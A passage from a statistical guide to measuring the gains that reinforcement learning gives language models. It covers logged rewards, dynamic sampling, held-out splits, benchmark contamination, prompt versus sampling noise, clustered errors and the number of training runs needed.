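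High variance does not guarantee a gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four public reward models compared, for every initial policy, but its proxy reward rose far more than the ArmoRM score. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and $J$ could in principle grow enough during training to offset a low variance. The correlations suggest this is not a serious problem in practice, although they come from only a few proxies.

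If a checker gives 1 or 0 and the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the variance of the reward on that prompt is $p(1-p)$. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves the prompt half the time and is zero when the policy always or never solves it. Prompts with zero variance contribute nothing to the update, so some training software removes them. This makes training more efficient but the training log harder to interpret.

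### Measuring the gain on training prompts

An evaluator can follow the Princeton protocol by fixing a random subset of the training prompts in advance, then scoring the initial policy and each saved checkpoint on it with the same sampling settings. The evaluator should draw the subset from the full list, including prompts that the software may later skip. If training stops before the end of the first pass, the policy will not have received some prompts in the subset, and the evaluator should count those as held-out.

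The training software already records the average reward of each batch, but this log is an unreliable substitute for a separate evaluation. It normally contains the proxy reward, and even when that nearly matches the ground truth, as it does with a good answer checker, the gain calculated from the log can be wrong.

Accuracy averaged over a training pass can understate the gain because the policy changes between batches. If accuracy climbs steadily from 0.40 to 0.60 during one pass, the average is 0.50, which reflects only half the gain and is not the final policy's accuracy. Comparing the first batch with the last avoids this problem, but the two batches contain different prompts, which adds noise to the difference.

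Filtering can do more damage. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system, built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, that samples 16 answers per prompt and discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. It keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step, called dynamic sampling, raised the final accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. But if the log averages only the prompts that survive, it can miss a large gain, as in this invented example:

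| Chance of solving the prompt | Share of prompts before training | Share of prompts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |

True accuracy rises from 0.35 to 0.60. Only prompts from the middle row pass the filter, so the logged accuracy is about 0.50 both before and after training.

Filtering also makes the policy look better on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, at least one of 16 answers will be right about 15% of the time. The prompt is logged only then, so its average logged accuracy is about 7%.

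*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes a different sampling method, notes that dynamic sampling leaves a narrow band of medium-difficulty prompts. The discarded share can be large. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports up to 3 to 9 times more samples generated for each batch, with some discarded by the filter and many others because the batch was already full. The filter's effect also changes during training, because the number of prompts the policy always solves grows.

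The logged reward may include more than correctness. DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a 0.1 rise in accuracy raises the reward by 0.2. It also subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 as an answer lengthens from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and a policy that writes very long answers could raise its logged reward just by shortening them.

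Sampling settings may also differ between training and evaluation. DAPO's evaluations use a top-p of 0.7, so the model chooses each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. Training usually samples from the whole distribution. Lowering top-p, like lowering the temperature, changes the policy being measured. Subtracting a score logged during training from an evaluation score would then mix the effects of training and sampling settings.

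DAPO reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and interprets this as a sign of overfitting. Overfitting may well be part of the explanation, but the two figures could also diverge without it, either because the training reward includes a length penalty or because the reported evaluations use problems from one competition instead of a random split of the training data. Scoring fixed subsets of training and held-out prompts with the same checker and settings would be a better test for overfitting.

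### Why the first pass is different

During the first pass through the training set, the logged rewards behave like held-out scores. The software scores each batch of outputs before it updates the weights on that batch, so the policy has not yet trained on those prompts.

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) analysed this idea in *Beating the Hold-Out* under the name progressive validation. Their procedure tests the current model on the next example, adds that example to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats. After $m$ examples, the average test error estimates the average true error of the $m$ models tested.

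Each test has to come before training on the same example. Model $i$ has trained on the first $i-1$ test examples but not on example $i$, so its error on example $i$ is an unbiased estimate of its expected error on new examples, whether the earlier training made it better or worse. If the test came after training, the model might have memorized the answer.

Blum and colleagues proved that the estimate is as reliable, in two respects, as one from an ordinary hold-out set of $m$ examples. For errors between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the estimate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, and the same bound applies to the probability that it falls below the estimate by more than $\varepsilon$. The expected squared error of the estimate is also no larger than that from testing the average model on $m$ fresh examples.

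Razin and colleagues' training set has 8,284 prompts. With that many prompts and rewards between 0 and 1, the first guarantee implies that the average logged reward is within about 0.015 of the true value with at least 95% probability. However, this true value is the average held-out reward of all the policies during the pass, and the last policy's reward is probably higher. To estimate a gain, an evaluator can save a checkpoint three quarters of the way through the first pass, then score both it and the initial policy on the remaining quarter of the prompts, which the checkpoint has not trained on.

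This works only if the prompts arrive in random order and none is a near-copy of an earlier one. The log must also include the prompts that dynamic sampling discards, because it selects prompts by how well the policy did on them. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) studies the same idea under the name "rolling validation" and gives conditions under which it identifies the better of two continually updated regression models. Those results concern squared error in regression, so they do not guarantee that the method will pick the better of two policies.

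By the second pass, every prompt has had a chance to influence the weights, and the policy may have learned something specific to it, so the logged rewards then describe performance on training prompts. Shang and colleagues trained for two passes. Only the rewards from the first half of such a run would resemble held-out scores, although a plot would show both halves as one continuous curve.

### Building a held-out set

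To track the held-out gain through later passes, an evaluator has to set prompts aside before training. The split should be random, because if the held-out prompts are newer or harder than the training prompts, a difference between the two gains may reflect the prompts instead of a failure to generalise. The held-out prompts should also stay out of any supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Otherwise the initial policy may already do unusually well on them, which leaves less room for a gain.

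A common problem with held-out sets is that they contain near-duplicates of training prompts. A public collection may contain the same question with different names or numbers, and a random split will put some copies in each set. Exact text matching misses many of them. For example, DAPO's developers rewrote mathematics problems so that every answer became an integer. One problem had the answer $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The new version says to write that answer as $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and give $k+m+n$, which is 19. If the original were in the held-out set and the new version in the training set, neither the full question nor the answer would match, but the mathematics would be the same. It is safer to group similar prompts first, by shared phrases or by a model's judgement of similarity, and then assign each whole group to one set.

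The held-out prompts need to be split into a validation set, which developers use to make choices such as the learning rate or the checkpoint, and a test set, which they use to report the result. If one set serves both purposes, each choice based on its scores fits the result to chance features of those particular prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 learning rates that are all equally good, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard error of 0.02. The best-looking one will appear about 0.037 better than it is, on average. Errors measured on the same prompts tend to be correlated, so the real exaggeration would often be smaller, but the best score would still be too high on average. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) studies this problem and offers an algorithm that limits what an analyst learns from each query, so that the analyst can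 reuse the held-out set safely. For most evaluators, it is simpler to leave the test set alone until every choice is final.

A random split can support claims only about prompts from the same source, so claims about other tasks need prompts from those tasks. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 80 machine-learning tasks and tested them on 25 "in-domain" tasks, which reused the training templates with new data, and 10 "out-of-domain" tasks, which had new data sources or new quantities to predict. For the larger of their two models, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 44.4% to 69.2% on the in-domain tasks, but only from 41% to 48% on the out-of-domain tasks. Ten tasks are too few to measure the second gain precisely, but an evaluator with only the in-domain tasks would probably have greatly overestimated how well the agent would do on unfamiliar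 data.

### Contamination by pretraining data

Even if a developer keeps a benchmark out of reinforcement learning, the policy may already have been trained on it, because the web pages used for pretraining often include benchmark problems and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. It can add to the measured gain, even though the initial policy was trained on the same pages, if that policy outputs a memorized answer only some of the time and reinforcement learning makes it do so more often.

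The issue became prominent after a model improved when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement from correct rewards did not seem to require it.

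Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had memorised the benchmark. They gave it the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly and whether it reached the right answer. For comparison, they repeated the test with a Llama model and with a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model.

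| Model | MATH-500: text reproduced | MATH-500: right answer | LiveMathBench: text reproduced | LiveMathBench: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The first row is hard to explain without memorisation. A capable mathematician could not usually answer a problem they had never seen with 40% of the text missing, and the Qwen model could not do so on the newer benchmark.

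Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, assembles arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never be positive. Wu and colleagues instead used a graded reward for an answer $a$ when the correct value is $b$:

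$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose correct value is 100 scores about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the 5-step problems and kept 300 for validation, and did the same with the 10-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the policy. They concluded that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500.

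The partial-prompt test is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. The training experiment is weaker evidence about why random rewards helped, because the two benchmarks differ in more than their age. RandomCalculation contains only arithmetic and uses a graded reward, so random rewards might fail there for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Later papers disagree about what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes them to memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models and argues that contamination alone cannot explain them. It proposes that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce one. However, its experiments focused on MATH-500, so they do not show what would happen on new problems.

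Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used new problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic with random rewards. In one experiment, they took a checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy and trained it on a fixed set of outputs. The mean gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 percentage points, although the best run reached 80% accuracy. With a different set of outputs, the mean gain was 13.7 points. These gains cannot come from memorised answers to the test problems. But the model may have seen many similar problems, because its developers had begun to train it on a mixture that included task-focused data.

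*Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open because the studies differ in their models, prompts and limits on update size. Contamination probably explains much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but the OLMo experiments make it unlikely that contamination fully explains random-reward gains in general. Either way, a gain on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that the reward taught the policy anything new.

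Evaluators can run the partial-prompt test and replace any benchmark that the model can complete from memory with problems that people wrote, or a program generated, after the model's pretraining. They can also train a control policy on random rewards and compare its gain with the gain from correct rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards. Random-reward runs vary widely, so the control needs several runs too.

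### Which prompts to use for which claim

| Claim | Prompts to score |
|---|---|
| Training raised ground-truth reward on the prompts it used | A fixed random subset of the training prompts |
| The improvement extends to new prompts from the same source | A test set from a random split, without near-duplicates |
| One setting or checkpoint is better than another | A validation set for the choice, then the test set for the reported gain |
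| The improvement transfers to other tasks | A separate set from those tasks |
| The policy did not just recall published answers | Problems newer than the model's pretraining data |

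## Choosing how many prompts and samples to score

Suppose an evaluator can score 5,000 outputs from each model, either ten for each of 500 prompts or one for each of 5,000 prompts. The second option gives a more precise estimate of the gain on new prompts. A short formula for the variance of the gain shows why, and when extra samples per prompt are worth scoring.

### The variance of an estimated gain

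To evaluate one finished training run, the evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random and samples $k$ outputs per prompt from the initial policy and $k$ from the trained one. The run's true gain on prompt $x$ is $g(x)=v(x;\theta_T)-v(x;\theta_0)$, and the estimate $D(x)$ is the mean score of the trained policy's $k$ outputs minus the mean score of the initial policy's.

The law of total variance separates the prompt noise in these estimates from the sampling noise:

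$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathrm{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}[D\mid x]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(D\mid x)\bigr].$$

On any one prompt, $D$ averages out to the true gain over repeated sampling, so the first term is the variance of $g(x)$ across prompts, written $\sigma_g^2$. The second term is the variance that remains when the prompt stays the same and only the outputs change. Averaging $k$ independent scores divides their variance by $k$, and the variances of the two models' averages add up. Let $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ be the variances of the ground-truth reward within a prompt, before and after training, averaged over prompts. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts then divides everything by $n$:

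$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_g^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2}{k}\right].$$

Miller uses the same expression to plan comparisons between any two models. The $\sigma_g^2$ term accounts for prompt noise. It is zero if training raises the expected reward by the same amount on every prompt, no matter how much the prompts differ in difficulty. The other two terms account for sampling noise, and only they shrink as $k$ grows. Differences between training runs would add another term.

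For example, suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and each model's reward has a standard deviation of 0.7 within a prompt. Then $\sigma_g^2=0.25$ and $\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2=0.98$.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Outputs from each model | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.026 |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.022 |
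| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.016 |

With 500 prompts, scoring ten samples per prompt instead of one nearly halves the standard error, but no number of samples can bring it below 0.022. Spreading the same total of 5,000 samples over 5,000 prompts lowers it to 0.016.

In the Pythia-2.8B experiment of Razin and colleagues, the variance within a prompt was 0.256. If the trained policy's outputs vary as much, 500 prompts with 10 outputs each give sampling noise of about 0.010. The prompt noise depends on how much the gain varies across prompts. If the standard deviation of the gain across prompts were 0.3, the prompt noise would be 0.013.

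The standard error over prompts already includes both kinds of noise, as in the cover letter example. Planning the next evaluation requires the separate terms, and estimating them takes at least two samples per prompt from each model. With $s_D^2$ for the variance of the values of $D$, and $s_0^2$ and $s_T^2$ for the average variances within a prompt,

$$\hat\sigma_g^2=s_D^2-\frac{s_0^2+s_T^2}{k}.$$

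Without the subtraction, the estimate of prompt variance includes some sampling noise. When Wang left out the subtraction with five samples per question on MATH-500, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Some papers estimate sampling noise by running the whole evaluation several times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. This wastes information, because five runs give only five numbers to compare. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, an estimate made this way had about 500 times the variance of one based on the spread of scores within each question.

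### Scoring both models on the same prompts

The formula assumes that both models answer the same prompts. If the evaluator draws a separate set of $n$ prompts for each model, differences in difficulty between the sets no longer cancel, and $\sigma_g^2$ gives way to the sum of two larger variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_{\text{unpaired}})=\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}_x(v_0)+\mathrm{Var}_x(v_T)+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2}{k}\right],$$

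where $v_0$ and $v_T$ are the expected rewards on a prompt before and after training. The extra variance is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_0,v_T)/n$. It is usually large, because a prompt that was hard for the initial policy tends to stay hard for a policy trained from it.

In the illustrative example, suppose that the expected reward has a standard deviation of 0.71 across prompts, both before and after training. With 500 prompts per model and 10 samples per prompt, scoring the two models on separate prompt sets gives a standard error of 0.047 for the reward gain, compared with 0.026 for a shared set. Separate sets would need more than three times as many prompts per model to match the shared set's precision.

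The analysis has to use the pairing too. Many papers report scores from before and after training, each with its own standard error. Combining the two standard errors as if the scores were independent, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives the unpaired standard error even when both scores came from the same prompts. This usually makes the gain look less certain than it is. Miller therefore recommends reporting the standard error of the question-by-question differences, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores so that readers can calculate it.

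Giving both models the same random seed doesn't make their sampling errors cancel, because their different weights soon turn the same random numbers into different text.

Everything else about the evaluation should also match. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same models' scores on the AIME 2024 competition differed by up to 8 percentage points across five computing clusters. Some of that was probably sampling noise, but an evaluator can rule out the rest by scoring both models on the same hardware with the same software. Changing only the evaluation software moved one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. A gain calculated from someone else's published "before" score could include such differences.

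### Spending a fixed budget

If the budget allows $B$ outputs from each model, then $n=B/k$, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{k\,\sigma_g^2+\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2}{B}.$$

The sampling noise depends only on the total number of outputs. For a fixed total, the prompt noise grows with $k$, the number of samples per prompt, because repeated samples leave fewer outputs for new prompts. The best plan is therefore to sample every available prompt once before sampling any prompt again.

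The same reasoning gives the number of prompts needed to detect a gain of a chosen size. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With the illustrative values, detecting a gain of 0.1 takes 964 prompts with one sample each, or 273 prompts with ten samples each. The ten-sample option needs fewer prompts but almost three times as many outputs from each model (2,730 instead of 964).

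Messing tested budget plans on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first and, once those ran out, new wordings of the instructions. The experiment estimated the accuracy of single models, so differences in difficulty between questions did not cancel. Repeats add less error when measuring a gain. With the illustrative values, taking three samples per prompt instead of one, while keeping the total number of outputs the same, would raise the standard error by 19%.

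The rule changes if prompts are expensive. A new mathematics problem may need an expert to write it and check the answer. If one prompt costs $c$ times as much as sampling and scoring one output from each model, the most efficient number of samples is

$$k^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_g^2}}.$$

For the illustrative values this is about $2\sqrt c$, so ten samples per prompt would be sensible if a prompt took 25 times the resources of a pair of outputs. Training prompts, and held-out prompts from a large public collection, take almost no resources to obtain, so ten samples are hard to justify on grounds of precision while unused prompts remain.

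Once the evaluator has used every prompt, extra samples per prompt help until sampling noise is small compared with prompt noise. In the example with 500 prompts, going from 10 samples to 20 doubles the computation but lowers the standard error only from 0.026 to 0.024. Extra samples from the initial policy are more worthwhile, because the evaluator can reuse them for every checkpoint and training run.

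Extra samples can also go to the prompts with the most variable scores. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a two-step form of Neyman allocation to do this. The evaluator first samples every prompt a few times, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to each prompt's estimated standard deviation.

Allocating samples by a standard deviation estimated in a first step can bias the result when scores are right-or-wrong and that step is very small. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the first step takes two samples. Both are right 81% of the time, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero, so the problem gets no more samples and keeps a score of 1. If the problem gets many more samples whenever one of the two is right and the other wrong, its expected recorded score is about 0.97 instead of 0.90. An evaluator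 can avoid the bias by using the first step only to set the allocation, giving every prompt some samples in the second step, and averaging only those.

### How large sampling noise is in practice

Wang measured prompt noise and sampling noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, and sampling noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. Models trained on similar data tend to do worse on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the prompt noise, but each model's answers to a given question still vary.

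For typical pairs of models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang gives these figures:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate problems, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

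Pairing and averaging work much better together than either does alone, because averaging doesn't remove differences in prompt difficulty, and random variation in the answers hides most of the benefit of pairing unless averaging reduces it.

Wang's comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint is closer to measuring a gain from training. Wang scored the runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In a paired analysis with one attempt per task, they differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The second figure compares two stretches of training instead of two single policies, but it shows how much of the original uncertainty came from sampling.

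In those runs, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. With 36 attempts per task, the two would be equal, and the combined standard error would be about a quarter of what it is with one attempt. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of prompts was typically less than half of that from sampling, close to the ratio in the illustrative example.

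The rule of adding prompts first still holds despite these results. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so averaging over several samples per question is often the only way left to improve precision. With a large pool of prompts, drawing one sample for each of many prompts reduces both the noise from the choice of prompts and the noise from sampling responses.

The balance between prompt noise and sampling noise may also differ for a gain from policy-gradient training. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, and the SWE-bench runs were unusually similar. A policy that has moved far from its starting point may have improved greatly on some prompts and got worse on others, which would increase $\sigma_g^2$. Temperature also affects the balance. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise was larger at 0.2,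 with about the same total. A small pilot with two or more samples per prompt will show which kind of noise is larger in a particular experiment.

Wang also offers the rule of thumb that, for right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's accuracy. For 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, this is 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of 3 points would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. A reader can use this rule to check a paper that reports no error bars.

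### Claims about the training set alone

The formula so far applies to claims about new prompts. For a claim about a training set of $N$ prompts alone, a correction factor reduces the prompt noise as fewer prompts remain unscored:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G_S)=\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_T^2}{nk}.$$

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an identity of the same form for scores from judge models. The factor has little effect when $n$ is a small part of $N$. If the training set in the illustrative example has 5,000 prompts and 500 of them are scored ten times each, the factor lowers the standard error from 0.026 to 0.025. Scoring all 5,000 leaves only sampling noise, with a standard error of 0.014 for one sample per prompt and 0.004 for ten.

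When a claim is about new prompts, some noise from the choice of prompts remains no matter how many samples each prompt gets. In the example, 5,000 held-out prompts with ten samples each give a standard error of 0.008, and unlimited samples per prompt would lower it only to 0.007.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls these two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and gives a separate confidence interval for each. In NIST's tests of 22 language models, the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, was much too large for claims about accuracy on the fixed list of questions.

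The opposite mistake, leaving out prompt noise, is more serious. Messing notes that several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and MLE-bench, report only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Their intervals are therefore too narrow for a claim about other tasks of the same kind.

When the evaluator scores the whole training set, the standard error should come from the variation within prompts, which cannot be estimated from one sample per prompt. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, solve this by repeating only some of the tasks. In their main example, they estimate the average score over 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. They use 1,100 outputs, running every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. The number of repeated tasks whose two outcomes disagree then bounds the error in the overall score.

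Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For 15 of 16 model configurations, their method gave narrower 95% intervals on average than choosing 1,100 of the planned runs at random. The median reduction was 30.6%. They measured single success rates. To measure a gain, the evaluator would need repeats from both the initial and the trained policy.

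### Prompts that come in groups

Dividing by $n$ is correct only if the prompts are independent. Many collections contain several questions about the same passage, or several versions of the same problem with different numbers. If training helps with one version of a problem, it probably helps with the others too, so ten versions contain less information than ten unrelated problems.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For a gain, the evaluator subtracts the overall gain $\hat G$ from each prompt's gain $D_i$, adds up the results within each group $c$, and squares the totals:

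$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\hat G)\Bigr)^2}.$$

If the deviations within a group mostly have the same sign, they add up to a large total, which makes the standard error large. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has each problem in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These ratios are for single models' scores. Pairing removes difficulty that both models share, so clustering may increase the standard error of a gain by less.

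*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that scores varied more between draws when the same number of problems came from fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of each of its school mathematics templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, a standard 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

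For $m$ prompts from each source, grouping multiplies the variance by roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between prompts from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so ten versions of each template multiply the variance by about 7.7. The 100 problems are then worth about 13 unrelated ones. Going from five versions per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. The budget rule therefore applies to sources before prompts: a new template is worth more than a new version of an old one, and a new version is worth more than another sample.

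Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu built nominal 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, they contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with tasks from two SWE-bench repositories. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match gave better coverage, of 93% to 98%. An evaluator measuring a gain should estimate $\rho$ from the prompt-by-prompt gains, because $\rho$ may differ for a single model's scores.

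### Small test sets

The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this interval on simulated right-or-wrong scores. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That error is modest compared with the error from ignoring groups of related prompts, but it grows as the number of questions falls and becomes serious with 10 or 20.

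The method fails completely when every score is the same. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100% in this case. The same problem arises for a gain when both models get the same questions right, because every difference is zero and the usual interval implies that the gain is known perfectly.

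For comparisons on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both models' accuracies and the correlation between their answers. They provide code for it and suggest using it to compare a model before and after training from human feedback. The method assumes one right-or-wrong answer per question. For averaged or continuous rewards, a simpler improvement is to replace 1.96 with a value from Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. With 30 prompts, the multiplier rises only to 2.05. With the three prompts in the cover letter example, it rises to 4.3, which widens the interval around the gain of 0.2 from ±0.30 to ±0.66.

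Scores on small competition mathematics tests can be noisy. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, with the largest on AIME and AMC. The 15-point figure is probably the full range of scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independently sampled answers cannot exceed about 9 points. In their table of final results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 2 and 8 points, and one more correct answer on that test raises the score by 3.3 points.

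Noise this large can easily look like a gain. The OpenRS developers had reported that reinforcement learning improved their models' scores by 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten seeds on AIME 2024, the three models scored only 0.2 to 2.6 points above their starting model, and no difference was statistically significant. They advise using at least ten seeds on tests this small.

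Averaging over ten seeds reduces sampling noise but not prompt noise. DeepScaleR, another model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and its starting model averaged 28.7%. The standard deviations between seeds were 6.6 and 4.8 points, so with ten seeds the difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. The 8.3-point gain is more than three times that, which is strong evidence of improvement on those 30 problems.

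A claim that the gain extends to similar problems needs a wider interval. If the true gain varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, prompt noise would add 3.7 points and raise the total standard error to 4.5. The gain would then be just under two standard errors. More seeds could not reduce the standard error below 3.7, but more problems could. DeepScaleR also gained 8.0 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which supports the wider claim better than more seeds on the 2024 problems would.

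## Choosing how many training runs to make

A single training run is enough to measure the gain of the model it produced. For example, a developer about to release a chatbot can test whether it writes better replies than the initial policy without repeating the training. A claim about the training recipe, such as that one algorithm raises ground-truth reward more than another, needs several runs, because anyone who repeats the recipe will get a different model and perhaps a different gain.

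Three runs per setting is common but often too few. Three runs can confirm a difference several times larger than the noise between runs, but five give a confidence interval about half as wide. Detecting a small difference can take dozens of runs.

### What differs between runs

In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran each of two training methods with three seeds, and the seed controlled only the prompt order and the sampling of outputs. Small early differences can grow because the policy is trained on its own outputs. A lucky output in the first batch changes the weights, which changes the outputs in the second batch, and so on.

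Some developers leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Part of the adapter starts at random values, which also depend on the seed. The fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* differed in these starting values and in the order of the data. They were supervised runs on a fixed set of examples, so there were no sampled outputs that could also differ between runs.

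Training runs with the same seed still vary because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the total is rounded. A difference in the last digit can change one sampled token, which changes the rest of the output and then the next update. Repeating a run with the same seed therefore shows some of the variation between runs, but it leaves out the effect of prompt order, so it is better to change the seed each time.

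Run noise also depends on which stages of training the experimenter repeats. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used four seeds for each of three model sizes, and repeated the supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training as well as the reinforcement learning. The retrained reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Their average raw scores varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.4, so raw proxy rewards from such runs are not comparable. Most of the other experiments described here keep the initial policy and the reward fixed, so their run noise comes only from the reinforcement learning.

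### Error bars over runs leave out prompt noise

In the cover letter example, extra runs left the prompt noise untouched. To see how much remains in general, let $\tau^2$ be the variance between runs of a run's true average gain. Split the prompt variance $\sigma_g^2$ into $\sigma_d^2$, for differences between prompts that all runs share, and $\omega^2$, for differences that appear only in a particular run. With $R$ runs, $n$ shared prompts and $k$ samples per prompt,

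$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{k}\right]+\frac{1}{R}\left[\tau^2+\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}\right)\right].$$

More runs shrink only the second part. The first part comes from the shared prompts and the shared outputs of the initial policy.

This example uses the earlier illustrative values, with 500 prompts and 10 samples per prompt, and assumes that the true gain has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. For simplicity, it also assumes that every run raises reward on the same prompts, so $\omega^2=0$.

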